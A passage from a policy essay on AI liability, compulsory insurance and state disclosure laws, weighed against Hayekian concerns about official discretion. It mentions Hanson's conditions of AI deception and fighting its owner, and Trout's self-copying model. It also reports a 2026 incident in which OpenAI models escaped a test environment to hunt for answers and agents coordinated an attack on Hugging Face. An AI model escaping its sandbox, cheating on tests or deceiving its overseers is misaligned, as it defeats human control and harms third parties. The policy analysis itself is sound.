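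This weighting limits what a developer could gain by suppressing the small accidents that lead to punitive damages while leaving the catastrophic risk alone, a danger that Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Halving the chance of a small accident doubles the award. But this works only while the firm can pay. A firm that cut the chance from 10% to 5% would owe about $198 billion after an accident and could pay only $100 billion, so its expected payment would fall by about half with no change in the catastrophic risk.

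American law does not currently allow such awards. A plaintiff who wants punitive damages must normally prove malice or recklessness, and most AI accidents will involve neither. Courts have also been reluctant, on due process grounds, to let punitive damages far exceed the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be constitutional. Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the loss, and a $49.5 billion award for the same $10 million of injuries would be nearly 5,000 times. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement. The constitutional limit on size is harder to change, although a statute that announced the formula in advance would at least give developers fair notice.

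### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson, an economist with libertarian leanings, proposes a simpler scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" means an AI system improving itself very quickly, escaping its owners' control and killing everyone. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, and wants a policy that would help a lot if they are right and do little harm if they are wrong. Like Weil, he reasons that for every such disaster there should be many near misses, and that punishing developers for near misses would discourage the worst case. He would also make liability strict, because nobody knows what proper care looks like here, and require developers to carry insurance to prove they could pay.

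The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, while M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose. N, unlike Weil's N, is just a count of how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
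- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Weil's drug trial would meet four of these conditions if the system had a wide range of tasks and its owner monitored it negligently. With $10 million of harm, M set at $10 million and F at 2, the developer would owe $20 million × 2^4, or $320 million. To reach Weil's $2 billion, lawmakers would need to set F a little above 3. For an accident that met seven conditions, the developer would owe $2.56 billion at F = 2 and about $328 billion at F = 4, so damages depend heavily on the choice of F.

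For a follower of Hayek, this formula has an advantage over Weil's. A jury would count conditions instead of estimating the chance of human extinction, and a developer could calculate its exposure in advance. However, the penalty does not track the danger. Nearly every frontier model has a wide range of tasks, so a developer cannot avoid that multiplier by being careful. The condition "values changing greatly" also leaves much to the jury's judgment.

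Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known predictors of AI catastrophe, told Hanson he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. Another writer, in a response also titled *Foom Liability*, at first took the scheme for a near-total ban on human-level AI but came to prefer it to a pause. This writer would require the most ambitious labs to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

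### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that juries would have to judge whether a developer took enough care on technical matters. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the experts who could help them often have close professional and social ties to the companies. Jurors also see the injured person in court but not the people the same model helped. Weil replies, correctly, that strict liability removes the question of care, but a punitive award requires an estimate of catastrophic risk, which is much harder than judging care.

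Weil's better reply is that a licensing official has to make a similar estimate with less evidence, before anything has gone wrong. But liability's advantage is smaller than this suggests, because under Weil's method the estimate must reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model. Experts may use the accident to choose which paths to catastrophe to study, but may not treat those paths as more likely because the accident happened.

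A newer worry is litigation finance, in which investors pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the damages. This can make cases longer and more expensive, and in most American jurisdictions the investors can stay anonymous. A rival company or a hostile government could use this to burden an American developer. Very large punitive awards would attract more of this money. Disclosure rules would deal with the secrecy, and Hanson later added that much of the award should go to a far more diffuse recipient than the victims, which would reduce the amount investors could win. But without outside money, a small clinic could hardly afford to sue a company the size of Google. Weil and Arnold expect excessive litigation to be least troublesome where the trigger is clear and rare, as with extreme accidents. They would let developers and customers divide ordinary losses between them by contract, but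 would not let those contracts cover losses to third parties, who never agreed to them.

Large developers can also afford years in court, while a small one may have to settle a weak claim. But limited resources can also lead a firm to take more risks, since a start-up with $50 million has far less to lose in a catastrophe than a company with $100 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that damages have little effect on a company that wrongly believes its model is safe, so the most confident developers may release the most dangerous models. Raising the damages does not solve this old problem with deterrence.

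Finally, the worst harm may leave no court to judge it. One participant in an online discussion of *Foom Liability* said that liability is for harms, not risks, and that after an extinction nobody is left to sue. Hanson and Weil agree, which is why both of their proposals rely on near misses.

### Should tort law lead or assist?

Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort law's role important but "subsidiary". Cases can take years or decades, most settle before a judge has explained the law, and harms such as election interference don't produce the usual kind of injured plaintiff. They would use lawsuits to fill the gap until Congress regulates, and afterwards to give companies a reason to do more than regulators require. Amodei, quoted in Reason, also thinks that safety needs regulation "in addition to" product liability and that neither is enough alone.

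Weil would instead rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill the gaps. He answers the complaint that liability law is slow by asking legislatures to set the rules in advance, since expecting to pay influences companies more than paying does. He rejects any cap on liability like the one that protects nuclear operators, because companies would then not have to pay for all the damage from the largest disasters.

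Weil acknowledges that liability law has gaps. If Meta released a model that anyone could download, Chinese developers learned from it, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and caused an accident, no court would make Meta pay for starting the race. Weil would consider direct rules for downloadable models, antitrust exemptions so that rivals could agree to slow down, and both rules and government help for companies that foreign states try to hack.

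The two positions are closer than they look, since both want a statute and accept some regulation. But the figures above show how much depends on the statute. Ordinary tort law gives a developer good reason to prevent accidents it can afford to pay for, but very little reason to prevent one that causes $10 trillion in damage. Without changes to punitive damages, or insurance on a scale that nobody has yet sold, liability alone does not cover most of the catastrophic risk.

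### Liability in Congress and the courts in 2026

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the draft concerns direct federal oversight. The liability clause would fit a case where a model breaks into bank accounts after an innocent customer tells it to make money. It fits less well when a model does exactly what a criminal intended. The clause's effect would depend heavily on whether a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would still have to pay.

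Other plaintiffs want courts to act before any catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or enjoyment. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei and Elon Musk, who have said that AI could destroy civilisation.

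The case faces obvious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under that California law have had to show that an unfair practice cost them money or property, and a risk to humanity is not a loss of that kind. But the plaintiffs want an injunction, a remedy unlike anything else in this section. A court order to do or stop doing something can prevent a disaster that no firm could pay for. The request also leaves one judge to decide whether five companies may continue their main business, under a statute that depends on the word "unfair", the kind of vague legal standard Hayek opposed.

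Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The court had not ruled by mid-November. After the September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether the lawsuit caused the pause, because the company was under pressure from several sources.

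In October, eight more states sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order forbidding the company to develop self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Hayek's test for licensing poison sellers would require written conditions for when a model counts as aligned with human values. Nobody has yet written them, so a judge who granted the order would have to invent them.

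## Would compulsory insurance put safety decisions in private hands?

People who distrust official discretion have reason to like a law that makes developers carry insurance, since private companies competing for business would work out how dangerous each developer is. An insurer has to answer nearly the same question as a judge who decides whether a developer may go on training models, but unlike the judge, it loses money when it is wrong.

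*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) tries to establish when insurers do this job well. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although other organisations funded the research. His conflict of interest probably matters less because he argues against requiring the everyday cover that firms like his employer sell.

### How an insurer regulates

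An insurer's main tool is price. If a developer's testing is poor, the insurer can charge more, so the developer pays for the risk every year instead of only after an accident. An insurer can also refuse cover until the developer adopts a specific safeguard, send inspectors, make the developer pay the first part of any loss, and reject a claim if the developer broke the policy's terms. Insurers have long used such methods. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and that car insurers later paid for crash ratings.

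An insurer cares only about harm its customer would have to pay for, so insurance addresses only the harms that liability law covers. Criminals cannot insure themselves against liability for their own attacks, and a developer's insurer will worry about such attacks only where courts hold the developer responsible for them.

Three old insurance problems are especially awkward for AI. The best known is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. A developer with $2 billion of cover has less reason to spend an extra month on testing unless its insurer would notice if it skipped the testing. Insurers would struggle to notice, because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

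Adverse selection occurs when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. Those who expect trouble buy the most cover, so the insurer raises its prices and careful customers leave. Frontier AI may have the opposite problem too, since a founder who badly underestimates the danger will see little point in insuring against it. A mandate helps with both problems by requiring everyone to buy insurance.

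Correlated losses hit many customers at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to a faulty AI agent. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the faults are unrelated, it will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the shops use the same model and one flaw would hit them all together, the average loss is still $10 million, but it comes as a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The insurer then needs about fifty times as much money in reserve. Insuring the developers themselves is harder still, because there are too few of them to spread the risk.

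### When Trout thinks it works

Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm where firms already take too little care, provided that the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard, the carelessness that cover encourages. Insurers can add little when a chatbot keeps giving bad advice, because customers abandon it. Customers put much less pressure on firms to prevent rare disasters that harm strangers. Trout's example is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

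He used to think that insurance mattered mostly because developers could not pay for such a disaster, but he reports with some surprise that he has changed his mind. He estimates that the most cover any company can buy is under $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise it, although smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Another $20 billion would pay for only 0.2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which supports his view.

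He finds the larger distortions among the developers themselves, beginning with the race between them. Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy it, so each firm does too little. One firm's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as happened to American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, yet each firm would prefer that the others paid to prevent it. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect unlikely disasters. A single insurer covering every developer would gain from research that helped them all and from any accident one of them avoided.

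Insurers put more effort into preventing harm when they have a few large clients than when they have thousands of small ones. People in the business told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. Insurers also do better under clear and strict liability, because under a negligence rule it can be cheaper to pay lawyers than to prevent harm. They do worse when criminals adapt to defences or when injuries appear decades later, as with asbestos. Mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record.

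Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes, but the policies would have to provide at least about $2 billion of cover without the usual exclusions. A developer could not insure itself through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout gathers from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of such cover would cost 6 to 10% of the sum insured each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. But he expects nobody would sell much more than $500 million of it. The government would then encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they did not, threaten to make the insurance industry supply the cover jointly.

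### Fuel tanks and oil wells

The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from gas stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could cover at least $1 million per accident if a tank leaked. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund that charged every owner the same fee, regardless of the tanks' age. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old.

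*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over fourteen years. Michigan's yearly rate fell from 6.51 to 2.56 leaks per 100 facilities after the change, while Illinois's fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's extra improvement of 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, by the same researchers for the Cato Institute, attributes about half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois to fewer leaks at stations that stayed open, and the rest to the closure of the leakiest ones.

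This is strong evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than the case for an AI insurance mandate. Michigan had older tanks and more leaks at the start, so it had more room to improve. Owners in all three states had to have some kind of cover, so the study shows that private pricing worked better than a flat public fee. It doesn't show that compulsory insurance works better than lawsuits. Government enforcement also continued throughout. Michigan inspected between 30 and 40% of its facilities each year, and an owner who hid a leak risked a federal penalty of $11,000 a day. Insurers also knew a great deal about how steel rusts, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how frontier models fail.

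In 2001 Texas began to require oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage that exceeded their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then produced less and did much less environmental harm, and that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain that other methods failed with small owners of underground storage tanks, who escaped fines by going bankrupt and ignored rules about managing risk. An AI mandate might likewise move business from start-ups to large developers such as Google. That could be good for safety, but it would also give those developers a reason to lobby for the mandate.

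### Nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than gas stations do, because a small number of firms run a small risk of an enormous accident. When the industry began, no insurer would cover a plant. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance and caps their liability.

Nuclear accident cover now has two layers, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for damage beyond the site, and no accident has yet used up this layer. If one does, owners owe up to $158 million for each of the country's 95 large reactors, plus a 5% surcharge. This second layer totals about $15 billion before the surcharge, and the two layers with the surcharge total a little over $16 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025)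 notes that owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full sum. If damage exceeds the total cover, Congress decides what to do.

Private insurers do regulate within this scheme. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts its prices to what the inspectors find. Insurers have also judged the danger better than the government. Trout reports that in the 1970s they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest official report at the time estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right. This fits Hayek's view that markets can use knowledge that governments lack, but the example may not carry over to AI, because reactors change slowly and a new generation of AI models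 appears every few months.

The plant at Three Mile Island was insured when it melted down. The operators founded an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after that accident. The industry's mutual insurer covers only the institute's members. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure. When that failed with one plant owner, the institute gave damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the dismissal of the owner's chief executive. Much of the institute's authority therefore comes from the Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. Believers in limited government hope insurance could replace this kind of licensing agency.

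### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers a technology closer to AI, has a worse record. For years insurers judged customers largely by long annual questionnaires that the customers filled in themselves. After a breach, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. This made lawsuits less likely to succeed but increased the risk of another breach.

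Cyber insurance was still profitable. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. Most policies had low limits or excluded the largest disasters, and insurers could set prices well enough from a customer's size and industry.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude from this record that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout concedes that insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but argues that premiums would still rise with the scale of a developer's business, which would slow the race a little. That is true, but a premium based only on scale works more like a tax on growth than a reward for care.

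His better reply is that cyber insurers have learned to scan customers' systems continuously and insist on precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Public rules helped improve private regulation here too. He credits laws that require companies to disclose breaches, because firms and insurers put more effort into preventing incidents when they have less room to hide them.

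### The AI insurance market in 2026

Many AI accidents are covered by insurance policies that don't mention AI. If a coding agent damages a customer's software, the developer's professional liability policy may pay. Insurers call this "silent" cover and have begun to remove it. In November 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

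Other companies are moving into the gap, and by January 2026 Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer were competing to sell AI-specific cover. The reinsurer Munich Re also sells a policy, and Chubb has a programme with Google Cloud. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to protect business customers from certain copyright claims. Most of this cover is for small or medium losses to customers, and businesses buy it partly because they cannot judge a young AI vendor themselves. Since companies are already buying and selling this cover voluntarily, there is little case for requiring it.

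Cover for catastrophes is harder to buy. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The largest liability policies in any industry, such as those for airlines, pay a few billion dollars at most. Trout reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced, over harms far smaller than those experts warn about. Google and Microsoft can insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. If Congress required $2 billion of catastrophe cover from outside insurers in this market and did nothing else, it would in effect order a pause.

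### A strict libertarian's case for a mandate

Some of the strictest libertarian premises lead to a much harsher mandate than Trout's. On this view, a factory that could do its neighbours more damage than it could ever pay for is committing a form of theft, because it puts their property at risk, keeps the profits and leaves them the losses. Requiring proof of insurance would then violate liberty no more than a law against stealing does.

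Ordinary insurance, like a lawsuit, cannot compensate anyone after human extinction, so an insurer would sell extinction cover cheaply. The developer would therefore have to pay people in advance for their consent to the risk.

That price is hard to set. Suppose the world is worth twenty years of its output, at $100 trillion a year, and that AI has a 0.4% chance of destroying it this century. The expected loss is $8 trillion, or $100 billion a year for eighty years, which the industry might just be able to pay. At 10%, the low end of an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the bill would be $2.5 trillion a year, which would close the industry. No market sets the probability, so whoever picks it decides whether anyone may build frontier AI. Some people would also refuse to consent at any price. Letting them refuse would make the scheme a ban, while overriding them would make the payment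 a tax. The argument gives a good reason to think that developers owe the public something, but it doesn't show how to calculate the amount.

### Where officials come back in

An insurance mandate is coercion, because the state has to stop or punish a developer that goes without cover. Mill's harm principle can justify that coercion where the harm falls on strangers. It gives much weaker support to compulsory cover for customers' losses, which customers can deal with in their contracts. Forcing insurers to sell the cover is harder to defend than forcing developers to buy it, since insurers have put nobody at risk.

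Once a mandate exists, its drafting determines how much officials have left to decide.

| Question | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy? | Developers above a spending figure in the statute | Developers that an agency considers dangerous |
| How much cover? | A sum in the statute | A sum that officials set for each developer |
| Which harms? | A list in the statute | Policy wording that an agency approves |
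| Who may sell? | Any insurer with a high enough private credit rating | Insurers on an official list |
| What if nobody sells? | The developer may prove that it has the money itself | Officials grant exemptions or make insurers sell |
| Who pays above the limit? | The developer | Congress or an agency decides afterwards |

The choices on the left are not always better. A fixed sum goes out of date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more or less solved this by tying the requirement to what private insurers will sell, and it raised the figure from $450 million to $500 million in 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. But a sum tied to the market would be very small for AI today. Letting developers prove they have the money respects their freedom and avoids an accidental pause. But it would also let the richest companies escape outside inspection, and Trout would forbid it because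 he sees the mandate's purpose as inspection more than money.

A government backstop, in which taxpayers cover the largest losses, leaves officials the most to decide. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stopped covering terrorism, construction projects stalled, and the federal government began backing terrorism insurance at subsidised rates. An AI catastrophe could have the same result. A government that carries this risk has good reason to dictate how developers behave, and developers who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers for this protection according to the risk they pose, but officials would then have to estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe.

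A mutual needs much less from the state, and it does put safety decisions in private hands, but they are the hands of the largest developers. If those developers owned the only insurer that would cover frontier AI, they would help set the terms on which a new rival could train a model. Federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the rule against boycotts, so the mutual could not shut the newcomer out, but it could still demand a high price or expensive precautions. The newcomer also could not go to court to claim a policy, whereas Hayek thought a qualified poison seller should be able to claim a licence that way. This matters little when ten insurers are competing for the business, but when there is only one, a licensing agency might give a developer more protection.

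## Are disclosure rules compatible with free speech and federalism?

A disclosure rule, like liability law, leaves safety decisions with the developer, but it requires the developer to tell outsiders what it has decided and, later, what went wrong. No insurer or official has to approve anything, which is why Ball, who thought most AI regulation premature, made an exception for transparency. Every frontier AI law that an American state has enacted centres on disclosure. Believers in limited government still worry that forcing a company to speak may violate the First Amendment, and that three states may end up writing the rules for the other forty-seven.

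### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that exceeds the compute threshold must report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short notice with each model that gives facts such as its release date, languages and intended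 uses.

The California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risks of internal deployment. The developer must follow this framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, along with the reason. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

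The assessments cover "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", a narrower category than the name suggests. It covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury caused by theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

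| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
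| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Every year, plus a fee |
| New whistleblower protection | For risk staff | None | For risk staff |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

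The Illinois dates come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois penalties and whistleblower terms come from the bill as it stood before final passage. Earlier drafts in New York had included both outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

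California's AI law gives whistleblowers strong protection, but covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not use a contract to silence them, and if an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer who trains models can still report lawbreaking under California's general whistleblower law, but has less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

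### What an official can order

California officials can order very little under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The law doesn't let the office demand documents that the statute doesn't list, delay a release or make a developer rewrite its framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, by suing. The Department of Technology reviews the 10^26 threshold every year but can only recommend that the legislature change it. Requiring legislation is slower than letting an agency update the definition, as Winter and Bullock would, but it keeps the choice with elected lawmakers.

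The attorney general does have to use judgment in one area, SB 53's ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, which covers more than the documents the law requires. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and "reasonable" is one of the words Hayek disliked. An attorney general with a grudge could search an executive's interviews for something to sue over. The suit would succeed only if a judge agreed, but a cautious company might still say less in public about the risks of its models, when the law is meant to get companies to say more.

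New York gives its officials more power. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the new office can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting or publication duties if it decides they would help safety and transparency. From 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mostly covers names, addresses, major owners and people to contact. The statute gives the office no ground for refusing a complete statement, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. In these respects the requirement resembles the licences Hayek accepted for sellers of poisons. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", so officials can decide what counts as complete. The Illinois registration rule has nearly the same wording.

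All three states also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so officials learn things that the public does not. This is sensible because a report might describe how to steal a model, but libertarians who like disclosure because it lets customers and journalists judge for themselves get less from these laws than their titles suggest. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not assess what federal officials might lawfully do with its model.

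### The first reports and the first gap

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that Ball advised, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. In a division of labour that Hayek might have approved of, the law lets companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own safeguards but requires them to show the evidence.

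There is little evidence so far. California's emergency office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 2027. The two episodes that people have argued about both involve OpenAI, and neither became public through a report to the state.

Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI had rated its new GPT-5.3-Codex model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring models with that rating to have special safeguards against deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI appeared not to have. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber skill with the ability to work alone for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

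This argument was possible only because the framework was public, which is a point in favour of disclosure. But the design is flawed because a developer writes the rule that a court will later apply to it, which makes a vague framework safer for the company than a precise one. The Midas Project has no right to sue, so it could only complain.

The second episode was much more serious. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, discovered an intruder that had taken more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models were responsible. KQED reported that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models had broken out of a testing environment to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board that agents were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack.

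This looks like what a frontier AI incident law should catch, but Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. The best remaining argument for requiring a report was that the models had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls. That argument depends on whether they did so "outside" a test designed to elicit deception, and the models were taking a test, but one of hacking skill. The Institute for Law & AI considered all three state laws and thought the answer "far from clear".

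A sceptic of regulation could correctly point out that the public found out anyway, from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators, but the victim happened to be a technology company that could detect and analyse the attack. A letter to OpenAI from several state attorneys general, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites a Reuters report in which company sources said OpenAI had not noticed for a week. A reporting deadline does not help if the developer has not discovered the incident.

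*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first, SB 1047. It would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it would have left developers and officials to argue about what "demonstrably" means. SB 53's threshold of fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage is much clearer, but it mostly produces reports of disasters that nobody could miss. A better rule would list easily recognised events that fall short of a disaster, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a computer outside its developer's control. It would give officials no more discretion than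 SB 53 does.

### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a state that orders a company to publish something has to justify the order. The difficulty of doing so depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that dictate the content of speech, the state must show that the order serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it usually loses.

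*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) created a more lenient test. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. It held that a state may compel an advertiser to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since applied the test to disclosure requirements that protect health and safety.

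*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited that test. California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost abortions and giving a number to call. The Court found, 5–4, that the clinics were likely to win because the notice described the state's services rather than their own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. But the majority added that it did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible".

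*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the precedent most dangerous to SB 53 because it concerned regular reports and comes from the federal appeals court that covers California. A state law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional, since a company's definition of hate speech reveals its opinion on a political question. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided less than three weeks before *X Corp.*, the same court upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and plan to reduce the risk.

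A developer could make a serious case from these two rulings. A language model outputs words, and SB 53 requires its developer to say publicly how dangerous those words could be. Experts also disagree about whether AI might escape human control, and some think the idea is confused. A company that agrees with them must still publish its approach to the danger.

The reply is that SB 53 covers the behaviour of a product the company sells, as *Zauderer* requires, and that nobody defends a right to commit cyberattacks or build biological weapons, whereas people disagree about hate speech. The law also does not prescribe a message. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could say the danger is imaginary if it believed this in good faith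 and on reasonable grounds.

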